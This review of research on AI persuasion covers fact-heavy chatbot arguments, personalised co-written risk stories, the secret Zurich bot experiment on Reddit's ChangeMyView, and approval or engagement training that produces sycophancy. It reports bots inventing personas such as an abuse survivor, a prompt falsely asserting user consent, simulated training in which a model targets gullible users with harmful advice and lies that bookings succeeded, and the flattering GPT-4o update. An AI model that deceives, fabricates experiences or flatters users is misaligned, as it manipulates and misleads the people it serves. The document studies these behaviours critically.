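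The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. People's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by almost 12 points out of 100, about twice as much as their ratings of how understood they felt or how much they enjoyed the chat. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. It also predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

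But the number of claims cannot explain everything. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, an increase of 54%, which implies that coached debaters made only four or five. They still tied with an AI that made about 12, so it seems that each of their claims was more persuasive or something else about them helped. The restriction also changed the length and speed of the AI's replies together. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, instant replies may leave people less time to counterargue. If so, many facts delivered quickly and an absorbing story might both work partly by keeping people from objecting.

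Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

### Raising money

The last experiment measured donations instead of opinions. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than a neutral chat did, and the AI raised 21.3 pence more. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later.

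The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. This differs from piling up facts about an issue, which was the worst of eight strategies for getting people to sign petitions. A person who already cares about hungry children may not need more figures on hunger but may want to know what 50 pence will buy.

Participants also rated the AI above the canvassers for stirring their emotions, which shows that a factual approach doesn't have to feel cold. However, they rated the AI higher on every quality the researchers asked about, so the ratings may mostly reflect a general impression of having been convinced. Claude always followed the same strategy, so the experiment cannot show whether a story about one child would have raised more money.

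### Do facts beat stories?

The Levers study is the best evidence that facts persuade better than stories, because it assigned the strategies at random. But it compared two instructions to a chatbot, and the instruction to tell stories may have produced poor ones. The models dated from 2025 or earlier, and nobody measured how absorbing their stories were. A chatbot also has no personal experiences to share. Participants knew that they might be talking to an AI, and knowing this can make a story less absorbing.

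A conversation of about seven turns leaves room for a list of reasons, but a story that stops whenever the user replies may never build suspense. An uninterrupted story might have done better.

The study's design may also have favoured facts. Participants had to explain their first rating in writing, which could have led them to expect reasons in return. In the health research described earlier, statistics influenced attitudes more and stories influenced intentions more, so a study of what people planned to do might have ranked the strategies differently.

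In 71% of their conversations, human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones. But the persuaders chose their own approach, and the analysis combined stories with the other two methods, so it could have missed an advantage for stories.

A chatbot can put facts into a story. If Tomas's third repair bill comes to £900 and the club costs him £60 a month, the reader can compare the figures as well as follow the events. In the Levers study, the instruction to choose freely among all the strategies did worse than information alone, but this result does not rule out a well-made combination.

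In the Levers study, the information instruction made GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 more persuasive but less accurate. Another AI model fact-checked the chatbots' claims and rated 81% as accurate across the whole study. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% and raised the number of claims from fewer than 10 per conversation to more than 25. At those rates, a user would hear about twice as many true claims with the instruction, but more than four times as many false ones.

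The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Telling one model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, though this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

People had little ability to spot the errors in the 2026 experiments, where the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Fact-checking software would have a different problem with stories, because an invented anecdote about a neighbour who sold her car contains almost nothing to look up. Such a story could mislead a user without lowering the chatbot's accuracy score.

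## Stories built from the user's life and invented life stories told by bots

A chatbot can combine personal information and storytelling in two ways. It can make the user the protagonist, as in the story of the nurse walking past frozen cars. Or it can invent a life for itself, for example by writing as a fellow night nurse who gave up her car last winter. In two experiments from 2026, stories about people's own lives made distant risks feel closer, but only one experiment found much change in opinions. Bots with invented lives changed Reddit users' minds far more often than human commenters did, but the data don't show whether the inventions helped.

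### How the As-If Machine works

People often give little thought to a risk that has never affected them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that helps people write a story in which such a risk disrupts their own lives. The system first asks about the user's circumstances. Four language-model agents, each with its own instructions, then turn the answers into material for the story. The table shows these steps for the version about an attack on satellites, with invented answers from the nurse.

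| Part | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intake form | Collects facts about the user's life | She lives in a suburb, pays for everything by card and has almost no cash. In an emergency she would want to reach her mother. |
| Opening event | Describes how the attack begins for her | The supermarket till rejects her card on the way to a night shift. |
| Predicted consequences | Lists how the attack would affect her | Cash machines are down and her calls don't connect. |
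| Plot | Joins the opening and the consequences into a sequence | On the second day she counts her coins and sets off on foot to her mother's flat. |
| Suggestions | Offers short continuations while she writes | She types "I tried her number again and". The system adds "the call dropped before it rang". |

The nurse would see only the opening, above the space where she writes. The fourth agent receives the hidden plot, so its suggestions keep leading her toward the planned events. A suggestion appears once she has written at least one full sentence and pauses for about a third of a second. She can press Tab to accept it or keep typing to ignore it.

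In early tests, users objected when the system completed a phrase such as "I was" with a feeling they did not have, so the researchers instructed it to suggest actions and surroundings and leave emotions to the user. In the finished satellite stories, words such as "street" and "kitchen" were typical of the suggestions users accepted, while "worried" and "panic" were typical of what they wrote themselves. Across both experiments, users accepted 4,068 of 23,496 suggestions, or about 17%.

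### Effects on closeness and opinion

The first experiment, in April 2026, covered science funding and had 1,007 participants, all American adults. Those who used the As-If Machine named their greatest health concern, described their finances and a typical Friday afternoon, and then wrote for six minutes. Their story began with a phone call to book a specialist. The scheduler told them the first free appointment was 14 months away, because the hospital had lost a federal training grant and was training fewer doctors. The second experiment, in August, covered the satellite attack, with 894 participants and seven minutes for writing.

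Each experiment had two comparison groups. One read a fixed story written by experts, which in the science funding experiment was about a girl who recovered from cancer thanks to a new immunotherapy, and in the satellite experiment was a NATO scenario about everyday life after an attack. The other group used the As-If Machine to write about something unrelated, either meeting a celebrity or hearing sounds turn into colours.

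Afterwards, participants rated how close the issue felt to their own lives (the researchers call this psychological closeness) and answered questions about policy. The table shows the As-If Machine's advantage over each comparison group, in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Closeness, against expert story | Closeness, against unrelated writing | Opinion, against expert story | Opinion, against unrelated writing |
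|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | 0.36 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Satellite security | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The effects on closeness were large and almost the same in both experiments. People rated how clearly they could imagine funding cuts affecting them on a scale from 1 to 9. Those who had written about their own delayed appointment averaged 7.6, readers of the cancer story averaged 6.7, and those who had written about something unrelated averaged 5.7.

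The effects on opinion differed much more. The 0.10 for science funding could easily be due to chance, and the confidence interval for the 0.16 only just excludes zero. Readers of the cancer story were also no more supportive of science than people who had written about celebrities, so the As-If Machine was compared with a story that had no detectable effect on their support.

For satellites, by contrast, an advantage of 0.54 is more than twice the typical difference between two forms of a persuasive message. Participants rated their willingness to vote against a candidate who had cut satellite security at 72 out of 100, compared with 62 among readers of the NATO scenario and 58 among those who did unrelated writing. The researchers recorded only their intentions, minutes after the task, and did no follow-up, so the effect may have faded within days.

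Participants knew they were writing with an AI, but those who viewed AI unfavourably shifted about as much as the rest. This is surprising, because labelling a finished story as AI-written makes it less absorbing. Perhaps a label matters less when the reader has written most of the story and supplied its emotions.

### Why familiarity mattered

Before the task, participants rated their familiarity with the issue from 1 to 7. The As-If Machine generally worked better on the less familiar participants, who chose 1 or 2. In the science experiment, its advantage over the expert story on opinions was 0.32 standard deviations for this group and zero for everyone else. On closeness, its advantage was 0.55 for this group and 0.16 for the rest.

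The pattern was weaker for satellites. Compared with the expert story, the effect on opinion was 0.68 for less familiar participants and 0.47 for the others, a gap that could be due to chance. Familiarity made a clear difference only in the comparison with unrelated writing.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that people have less settled opinions on unfamiliar issues, which would also explain why opinions on satellites moved more than those on science funding. In two years of US national news, they found 493 stories that mentioned science funding and 17 that mentioned satellite or space cybersecurity. In the comparison groups, political ideology explained 3.9% of the variation in opinions on science funding and 0.7% on satellites. In their written feedback, participants in the science experiment also mentioned their existing views about twice as often as those in the satellite experiment.

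The questions may explain part of the gap. The science experiment measured opinion with only two. The first was how much people had benefited from American science over the past decade, and a story about a future appointment gives them little reason to reconsider that. The second was what share of federal spending should go to the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. Answers to the second averaged between 17% and 19%, with a standard deviation of more than 20 points, and that much variation can make a real change hard to detect. The satellite experiment used seven direct questions about importance, spending and voting.

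The success with unfamiliar issues seems to conflict with the Harborview experiment, where tailoring backfired with people who had no opinion yet. But the personal details in that experiment were irrelevant to the issue. In the satellite story, the user's details determined how the attack would affect them. A person with no cash at home, for example, has a reason to care whether card payments work.

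### Closeness and absorption

The science experiment gives a reason to doubt that these stories worked by absorbing people, which is how the usual theory of narrative persuasion would explain their effect. Readers of the cancer story rated its emotional effect on them higher than users of the As-If Machine rated that of their own stories (4.6 against 4.0 out of 7), but they felt it was less close to their lives and were slightly less supportive afterwards.

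Ashkinaze and colleagues examined this more formally by combining both experiments and comparing the As-If Machine with the expert stories. The As-If Machine raised absorption by 0.23 standard deviations, but by only 0.01 after they adjusted for closeness. It raised closeness by 0.37, and still by 0.26 after they adjusted for absorption.

They then estimated how much of the effect on opinion came from closeness and how much from absorption. Closeness by itself accounted for 0.15 standard deviations. A further 0.05 came from closeness making the story more absorbing, and absorption without closeness contributed nothing. About 40% of the effect remained unexplained. The small contribution from absorption agrees with older research, which found that absorption explains little of the advantage stories have over other messages.

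This analysis cannot show that closeness changed anyone's opinion. People answered all the questions in one sitting, so someone who had come to support more spending might then have rated the issue as closer to their own life. The questions also overlap. For one closeness item, participants said whether satellite security felt relevant to their lives, and for one opinion item, they said how important it was to them personally. A person who wants to be consistent will give similar answers to both. However, the As-If Machine also increased willingness to vote against cuts, which is different from relevance, so overlapping questions cannot be the whole explanation.

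Relating a policy to someone's life can also distract them from the policy. In the science experiment, about 13% of the substantive complaints came from people who had focused on their own predicament rather than on science funding. Some satellite stories described the disruption vividly without explaining how better security would have prevented it.

Concrete details were risky too. The 14-month wait was the second most common theme in both praise and criticism of the science story, because it made the problem vivid to some people and unbelievable to others. In the satellite experiment, implausibility was the most common complaint. Two people objected to personal details that were wrong, including a phone call to an aunt who had died.

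### Missing comparisons

The experiments tested the As-If Machine as a whole, and the groups differed in several respects, so the results do not show how much of its effect came from personalisation.

| Group | Covers the policy issue | About the user's own life | User helps to write it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As-If Machine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expert story | Yes, with a different plot | No | No |
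| Unrelated writing | No | Yes | Yes |

The As-If Machine's advantage over the expert story could come from the personal details, the act of writing or the plot. In the science experiment, the personalised story was about a delay in care and the expert story was about a cure, and a threatened loss may make a better case for funding than a past success. The unrelated writing task also included personal details and co-writing, but it was not about the issue being tested. Comparing it with the As-If Machine therefore shows that writing about satellites raises concern about satellites, but people might have become just as concerned without personalisation.

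To isolate the effect of the personal details, the researchers would have needed a group that used the same system to write about the same attack, but with a stranger such as Tomas as the protagonist. If those writers had become equally supportive, a developer could get the same effect without an intake form or any personal data. Another group could have read a finished story about their own lives to test whether the writing mattered, since people may persuade themselves while working out what they would do without cash. Opinions had no clear link with the amount of AI text that people accepted or with their sense of control over the story, but this is only weak evidence about the effect of writing.

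The operator writes the scenario, so the same method could make an exaggerated or invented danger feel close. In these experiments, people at least knew they were imagining events.

### The Zurich experiment on ChangeMyView

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on the Reddit forum ChangeMyView to see how often they would earn a delta. They stayed anonymous but described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). For each new post, the system worked in six steps:

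1. A language model screened out posts that required knowledge of events after 2023.
2. The system randomly assigned each remaining post to receive a generic, personalised or community-style reply.
3. For personalised replies, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation.
4. The system generated 16 candidate replies. The generic and personalised ones came from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. The community-style ones came from a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on comments that had earned a delta.
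5. Another model judged the candidates in pairs in a knockout tournament.
6. An account that looked like an ordinary user's posted the winner, usually after a delay of around 15 minutes.

A researcher checked each comment for harmful content before it was posted. This delay made the accounts look more human, since a 200-word reply within seconds would have been suspicious.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions to the profiling model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. In *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the software developer Willison quotes a planned prompt for writing the replies, which ruled out lying about facts and real events but allowed the model to "make up a persona and share details about your past experiences".

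The researchers reported preliminary results for 478 posts:

| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| Community-style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

Personalised replies ranked in the 99th percentile of individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) singled out these replies as surprisingly effective, but the generic ones did almost as well. If the three groups were about the same size, the gap between 18% and 17% is about two deltas. Using the profile had no detectable effect, as in most experiments on opinions.

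The community-style replies did worst, even though their model was trained on comments that had changed people's minds. But they came from a single model, while the other replies came from three, so the difference may have nothing to do with the style.

#### The human baseline

Comparing bots with people is harder because human commenters choose which posts to answer rather than being assigned them at random, and many reply quickly with little effort. The researchers limited the baseline to direct replies to the original post, which the forum's rules require to challenge the poster's view. They also credited a comment with any delta awarded later in the discussion below it. The gap remained after they adjusted for how soon each comment appeared.

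Deleted posts are another problem. The bots commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers discarded 583 because they were later deleted. If people who hadn't changed their minds were more likely to delete their posts, the bots' success rate would look too high. But even if none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the bots' overall rate would have been about 7%, assuming groups of equal size, which is still more than twice the human rate.

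Alpert and Adams (2025), in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person or a program’*, also criticise the lack of controls for trolls and other bots. Some of the posters the bots apparently persuaded could themselves have been language-model bots. A delta records only what a poster was willing to say in public at the time, and the experiment did not test whether the new opinion lasted.

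### How the bots used invented lives

404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes several of the comments. One account posed as a man whom an older woman had abused when he was 15. Another criticised the Black Lives Matter movement "as a Black man", and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. Willison gives the example of a supposed centrist who describes his wife's Salvadoran family, most of whom have never voted Republican but want tight immigration control.

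First-person accounts like these serve as evidence as well as stories. Readers cannot check them, and questioning them would mean suggesting that a stranger is lying about abuse or about their own family. Some of the invented speakers also took a side that readers might not expect, which could make them seem more honest. For example, a Black critic of Black Lives Matter does not appear to be defending his own group.

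Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, measured how common such claims were in 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released with Reddit's permission. In total, 1,783 comments were posted, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. The released comments came from 33 accounts and had a median length of 226 words. Jaidka and Ahmed used Llama-3.3-70B to label each one.

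| Feature | Share of comments |
|---|---|
| Disagrees with or corrects the poster | 93.3% |
| Refers to outside sources such as studies or laws | 74.8% |
| Concedes a point or agrees in part | 72.6% |
| Appeals to the writer's own experience | 64.7% |
| Claims an identity in the first person | 42.9% |
| Claims formal expertise or training | 3.9% |

Any personal experience that a language model reports is invented, so if the labels are right, nearly two-thirds of the comments contained an invented experience. Most of these were probably less dramatic than the cases in the press. In one comment, for instance, the writer claims to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explain social issues better than most political analysts.

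The bots seldom claimed qualifications and posed mainly as people who had lived through something or seen it first-hand. They also used invented experience to support general claims. The model classified 43.8% of the comments as using a vivid case in place of evidence of how common something is. For example, the shelter worker who has "seen firsthand" what a public debate does to victims presents her experience as evidence about victims in general.

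Jaidka and Ahmed compare these figures with earlier studies of human comments on the forum. Most of those comments contained no appeal to authority. When people did appeal to authority, they relied on experience more than on outside sources, whereas the bots used both heavily. But the human comments came from different discussions and studies, so differences in topic may account for some of the gap.

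The researchers checked 100 of the identity labels and found no systematic errors, but they relied on earlier tests of the coding scheme to validate the labels for appeals to experience. Another category, references to the other person's identity, appeared in 46.1% of comments. That figure is a poor measure of how often the bots used their profiles, because the researchers' examples include general mentions of teenagers and Americans.

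Bots had claimed invented lives before the Zurich accounts did. Willison recalls that Meta's AI once posted in a Facebook group as the parent of a gifted child in a New York school programme. Unlike the Zurich accounts' comments, that one was labelled as Meta AI, so readers could tell that the child did not exist.

### Objections, defence and outcome

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users on 26 April. They objected mainly that nobody had agreed to take part. The researchers had also broken the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, profiled users without permission and impersonated victims of abuse. One moderator told Retraction Watch, in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, that the forum gladly helps researchers who ask first, but that these researchers had manipulated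 its members instead of only observing them. The moderators also pointed out that OpenAI had tested persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without experimenting on its users.

The researchers answered that telling people about the AI would have made the study unworkable. A malicious operator would not announce its bots, so the team wanted to see how people respond when they suspect nothing. They apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They also said they had reviewed every comment and that none argued for a harmful position.

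The university's ethics committee had considered the project in April 2024, as one of four studies on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules, but this advice was not binding. According to Alpert and Adams, the researchers originally planned to use arguments based on values and never sought approval for the switch to personalised replies.

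The university at first defended the project. It told the moderators that the study offered important insights, that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate, although it had formally warned the lead researcher. Reddit then banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands. Within days, the university said that the results would not be published, a decision it attributed to the researchers. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the researchers made a fuller apology and permanently stopped using the data. The ethics committee plans to review studies more strictly and to consult online communities before future experiments.

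The affair also cast doubt on the researchers' warning that bots could blend into online communities. They had reported that users never voiced a suspicion that an AI was writing the comments, but Reddit told Research Live that it had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. Alpert and Adams give the number as 21 of 34.

### Did the invented stories cause the success?

The bots often invented experiences and often earned deltas, but the experiment cannot show whether the inventions made their comments more persuasive. The researchers randomly varied whether the system had a profile of the poster and whether its model had learned from successful comments, but they did not include a comparison group of bots limited to true statements.

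Comparing the bots with people does not solve this. Willison argues that the result may show only that debaters who can fabricate personal stories do better than debaters who stick to the truth, whether or not they are machines. The bots also chose the best of 16 drafts, cited outside sources in most comments and never got tired. Any of these advantages could explain a higher success rate. The large number of factual claims is a particularly plausible explanation, because it predicted persuasion well in other experiments.

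The released comments can't settle the question either. They aren't labelled by model or by which of the three groups they belonged to, so nobody can check whether, for example, community-style replies contained fewer invented lives. Jaidka and Ahmed studied what the bots wrote but did not test which tactics earned deltas. Even if comments with invented experiences had received more deltas, the topic could explain the difference. A bot is more likely to invent a past in a discussion of abuse than in one about supermarket chicken, and people may be more or less willing to change their minds on topics like abuse.

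A proper test would use one model and randomly vary what it may claim. Some car owners could read a post whose writer claims to be a night nurse who gave up her car. Others could read the same events told about someone else or as an openly fictional example, and a final group could read the argument without a story. In the older experiments on "Murder at the Mall", the story had much the same effect whether it was presented as fact or fiction. If that held here, the bots would have gained little by lying. It might not hold in a debate, where readers use the speaker's experience to judge whether a claim is true.

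Researchers could run this test with volunteers who have been warned that some of the messages may be invented. But the warning may make them trust every personal story less, which is why the Zurich researchers kept their experiment secret.

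## Training and design for approval, time spent and sales

The Zurich researchers intended to change people's minds, but a chatbot can also influence its users without anyone intending it, if its developer trains it to increase their approval, the time they spend or the amount they buy. Companies have trained real products to increase approval and time spent, and in 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that made a ChatGPT model flatter people too much. The evidence that such training can lead a chatbot to single out vulnerable users comes from simulations.

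### How a chatbot learns to please particular users

The developer records how users react to each reply, for example with a thumbs-up, another message or a purchase. The developer then trains a reward model to predict these reactions from the conversation and any user information supplied with it. The reward model's scores are used to choose among candidate replies or to train the chatbot further. The developer then records how users react to the new replies and repeats the process.

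Suppose 1,000 people show a chatbot their business plans. Most want criticism, but 100 want reassurance. These invented figures give the share of replies that earn a thumbs-up.

| Users | Frank reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 900 who want criticism | 70% | 50% |
| 100 who want reassurance | 40% | 80% |

If the system cannot tell the two groups apart, frank replies get more approval overall, at 67% (0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 40) against 53% for flattery. But the chatbot's memory may contain clues, such as earlier chats in which criticism upset a user. The system can then raise approval to 71% by flattering only the 100 users who want reassurance. Nobody has told it to flatter anyone, and a tester who reads replies at random will find about nine frank ones for every flattering one.

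Even if only 20 of the 1,000 users want reassurance, a system can learn to flatter them if it is trained on enough of their conversations. Flattering them raises overall approval by just 0.8 percentage points, but in those conversations flattery still gets twice as many thumbs-up as frankness.

Ordinary chatbots already persuade differently depending on the topic. *Spontaneous Persuasion* found at least one persuasive technique in 7,654 of 7,657 replies from simulated conversations in which nobody had asked for persuasion. The audit counted any appeal to logic as a persuasive technique, so this figure is less alarming than it may seem. Encouragement appeared in 53% of replies about mental health, compared with 20% of all replies.

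### Companion bots trained for longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app for companion chatbots. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) describe how the company trained reward models on its users' behaviour. One predicted whether the user would keep writing after a reply, and another whether the user would accept the reply or request a new one. The app generated four candidate replies and sent the one the reward model scored highest.

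The researchers randomly assigned new users to these versions or to the same bot without a reward model. The table gives the relative increases over 30 days.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps writing | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

A 30.3% increase would mean, for example, that 13 users in 100 came back instead of 10. In other tests, the best reward models lengthened conversations by up to 70%. Of the three versions in the table, the one that produced the longest conversations was the worst at bringing users back, so which version looks best depends on the measure a developer chooses.

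This is strong evidence that training on engagement works in a real product, even with a language model that was very small by current standards. It is weaker evidence about personalisation, because the reward model received only the last part of the current conversation and so could respond to a user's mood but not to a stored profile. Irvine and colleagues measured conversation length, return visits, ratings and requests for new replies, none of which shows whether the extra time benefited users.

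### Simulated users who reward harmful replies

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when some users reward harmful behaviour. They had other language models play the users of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model with safety training. These simulated users approved or disapproved of the model's replies, and repeated rounds of training made approved replies more likely.

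Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In conversations resembling therapy, the chatbot encouraged people to take drugs, steal or use violence when that was what they wanted to hear. In another setting, its booking tool always failed, and it learned to tell users that their tickets were booked, which they approved of because they could not see the error.

The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. These users' descriptions suggested that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested independence. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did so from other clues when the descriptions did not mention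 gullibility.

The usual safeguards did not work well:

- **Safety examples.** Adding them to the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data.
- **Filtering.** A second model that removed harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk people out of their trips instead, for instance by bringing up the weather in New York.
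- **Standard tests.** Tests for sycophancy and toxic language often registered little change. They missed the problem completely when only 2% of users were gameable.

Williams and colleagues decided in advance what their simulated users would reward, so their results show what this training can do if such users exist, but not how many real people would approve of harmful replies. The models are also old and small, although the harmful behaviour appeared in every size of Gemma 2 the researchers tested, up to 27 billion parameters.

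### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

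The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that this and other changes, including some to memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release. But the company released the update because its other tests looked good and the small group of users who tried it liked it. The user trial's measures included thumbs-up ratings, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to get them.

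This is the clearest case of approval training going wrong in a widely used product. OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of approval training. It also doesn't show that the model flattered some users more than others.

### How much flattery people reward

People seem to reward agreement, but less than this episode might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) examined three large collections of human choices between chatbot replies, of the kind developers use to train reward models. In two of them, people chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, the margin was only 1.5 points.

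Much of this preference for agreement was harmless, because people often favoured it when the user was right. When the user made a mistaken moral claim, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, but annotators in a project designed to collect diverse values in five countries slightly preferred the less agreeable one.

Developers also use language models to judge replies, and this too can introduce sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the rules rewarded replies for avoiding corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

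The researchers then trained a small model under rules that promoted each of 20 such qualities, and under rules that promoted the opposite. The model wrongly agreed with users 39.9% of the time when the rules promoted the qualities and 36.9% when they promoted the opposite. The gap is modest, especially since the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce it. When they picked 20 qualities at random, the effect went in both directions.

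Experiments with live chatbots suggest that people like the amount of flattery they are used to. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. One version endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, and the other was less sycophantic. People rated the first version's replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more.

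Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini on policy discussions and email writing, with about 200 people in each study. Users found the version that put accuracy first less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary one. But in a separate test in which a user kept pushing for wrong answers, the accuracy-first version was 81.9% accurate, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary one. Users rated two versions instructed to be more sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one.

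In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that people considered an extra-sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than a normal one. They also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models and saw no trend toward more sycophancy over time.

If users on average don't want more flattery than they already get, training for approval is unlikely to increase it for everyone. But a minority may still want more, as in the business-plan example, and a chatbot that can identify them could flatter them more without annoying other users.

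### Does memory make chatbots more sycophantic?

Memory often makes models more agreeable, though it hardly changes some recent ones. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 students. They asked five models about ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. Each model answered without context, with a student's conversations, or with a memory profile summarising those conversations. The table shows the share of answers that did not even hint that the user was at fault, and how context changed that share.

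| Model | Without context | With conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No clear change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | No clear change | No clear change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much bigger effect than the conversations it was based on. The profile came with an instruction to personalise, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the student.

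*Recalling Too Well* (2026) also found that memory systems made models more sycophantic than the plain chat history did. In its tests, invented users expressed a misconception in conversation. The step that extracts memories from the chat added substantially to the sycophancy, possibly because a summary keeps the user's belief but drops the chatbot's correction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models with messages that invited wrongful agreement, each written for a particular fictional person. Placing that person's profile directly before the message raised the rate of wrongful agreement by 7.0 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers can apparently avoid most of it. The effect was smaller when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

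#### Is the flattery personal?

The evidence conflicts on whether models adapt their flattery to the individual. In the tests by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, giving the model somebody else's profile made little difference, which suggests that the fit between profile and user matters. But conversations with a different invented person raised wrongful agreement slightly. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that most questions that produced sycophancy did so with most user profiles, and only 5.5% of cases were specific to a few profiles.

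Jain and colleagues likewise found that advice was no more flattering when a model inferred the student's personality more accurately. But political explanations moved closer to a student's own views, by between a quarter and half a point on a four-point scale, if the model had inferred those views accurately.

A user profile seems to make many models generally more agreeable, while accurate knowledge of the user affects how they frame politics. These effects are weaker than the targeting in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. The later studies used researchers' own test questions and memory set-ups, so they do not measure how often memory causes sycophancy in everyday use of ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI reported in 2025 that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase.

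### What sycophancy does to people's judgement

After one conversation about a real conflict, people who had talked to the more sycophantic chatbot were surer that they had been in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic chatbot mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be part of the reason.

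The experiment measured people's intentions and did not check whether they later apologised. It also compared two chatbots, so it cannot show whether talking to the sycophantic one was worse than talking to nobody.

Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who used a chatbot with people who received no advice. Their 1,500 participants made decisions from a set of 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Each person first said which way they were leaning. The chatbot was sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet the choices of people leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those of people without a chatbot. If people had simply followed the chatbot, their choices would have moved further apart, as 82% of the 249 researchers asked to predict the result had expected.

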